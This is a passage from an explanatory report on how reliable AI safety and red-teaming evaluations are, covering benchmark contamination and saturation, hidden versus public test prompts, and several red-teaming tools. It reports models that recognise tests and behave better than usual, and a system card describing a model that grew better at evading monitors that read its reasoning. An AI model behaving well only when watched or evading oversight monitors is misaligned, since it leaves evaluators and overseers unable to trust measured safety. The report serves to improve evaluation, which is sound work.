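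Developers can also train a model until it passes a known test. This is partly what safety tests are for, and users benefit if an old jailbreak stops working. But passing is then a less reliable sign of how the model will handle attacks the developer hasn't seen. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes NVIDIA as saying it uses garak as a "highest-priority assessment of models before release". A good garak score for an NVIDIA model is therefore weaker evidence than the same score from a test NVIDIA had never used, even if nobody there intended to game the results.

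Public benchmarks can also stop showing differences between the best models. Ulurmak and Kurban describe an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had this problem to a high or very high degree. It affected 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old, so newer tests were only somewhat less prone to it. Some of this reflects real progress, since a test that every good model passes may have become too easy.

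SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix bugs in real software, had more serious problems. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 page *SWE-bench Verified*. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, which could raise scores. Many of the test cases that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, which could lower scores. SWE-bench Verified measures coding ability, not safety, but it shows that a benchmark used by many developers can still contain faulty test cases.

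A third problem arises when a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. Suppose a model does something harmful in 10% of real tasks, never does so when it recognises a test, and recognises 70% of tests. Testers will measure a failure rate of 3%. If a thousand more people run the same tests, the estimate will become more precise but no closer to 10%.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, November 2026). Testers can't rely solely on a model's written reasoning to tell whether it has detected a test, because it may do so without mentioning it.

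Anthropic says Petri's Dish add-on makes the test set-up "far more realistic" by copying a model's real deployment, though models may still be able to tell that they are being tested. The add-on works best with the real system prompt and software, which developers have for their own models but outsiders may have to request.

### Hidden prompts, new scenarios and several tools

Keeping test prompts secret is the most direct way to stop models from learning them. Testers can also use secret prompts to check whether public ones still work. Suppose a model fails 2% of 500 public prompts and 9% of 500 secret prompts of the same kind and difficulty. The gap of seven percentage points is about five times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The model has probably learned to handle the public prompts specifically.

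However, keeping tests private makes their flaws harder to find. Outsiders found garak's weak judges because they could read the code and rerun the tests. If NVIDIA had kept the "misleading" test private, users might have gone on trusting a judge that was almost always wrong. A private test can also favour some models by accident, and companies with poor scores could not check whether this had happened. Gray Swan's private tests have this problem, although the company publishes its results.

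Hidden prompts may not stay hidden, because a tester who sends them to a commercial model also sends them to the company that runs it, which may keep a record. Abbas and colleagues found that researchers restricted access to private test sets in different ways, which made it hard for Inspect Evals to get results on them. They proposed a trusted central body with a common procedure. Both developers and testers would have to trust it, and everyone would depend on it to notice its own mistakes.

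A steward can reduce these drawbacks by hiding only the prompts, which an open licence on the harness allows. If the harness and the judge are open, outsiders can run the judge on their own examples and measure its errors. The steward can also let a few independent reviewers see the prompts, then publish each set when a new one replaces it. Reviewers could find a faulty test while it was still in use, and everyone else could check it after publication.

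Writing new scenarios for each test makes memorisation less useful without requiring secrecy about the method. GovTech suggests giving a language model well-known public prompts as examples for writing new ones. It also warns that some automated methods are expensive because they need several models to write and refine each attack. New scenarios also make results harder to compare, since two models may face scenarios of different difficulty. A tester can avoid that problem by running one new set on every model, but the set is then fixed and developers can learn it.

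New scenarios also depend on the model that writes them. If most Petri users chose the same auditor model, they could run thousands of different conversations and all still miss a situation that the model rarely generates. Running half of the scenarios with an auditor from another developer might therefore find more kinds of failure than running twice as many with a single auditor.

Using several independent tools keeps everything open to inspection, but the GreyZone results suggest that the gains are modest if those tools use the same attacking model. In GreyZone, DeepTeam found nothing that the other three tools had missed. Testers should get more from tools that differ in the attacks they try, the models that write those attacks and how they detect a successful attack. In the 2024 comparison, PyRIT added the one category of attack that garak lacked.

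A small team that can't run several full sets of tests could run one broad scanner several times, use a second tool for the kinds of failure that matter most, and label a few hundred answers by hand to check the judge. If the team contributes new tests or corrections to the open tool, other users can apply them to models the team will never see.
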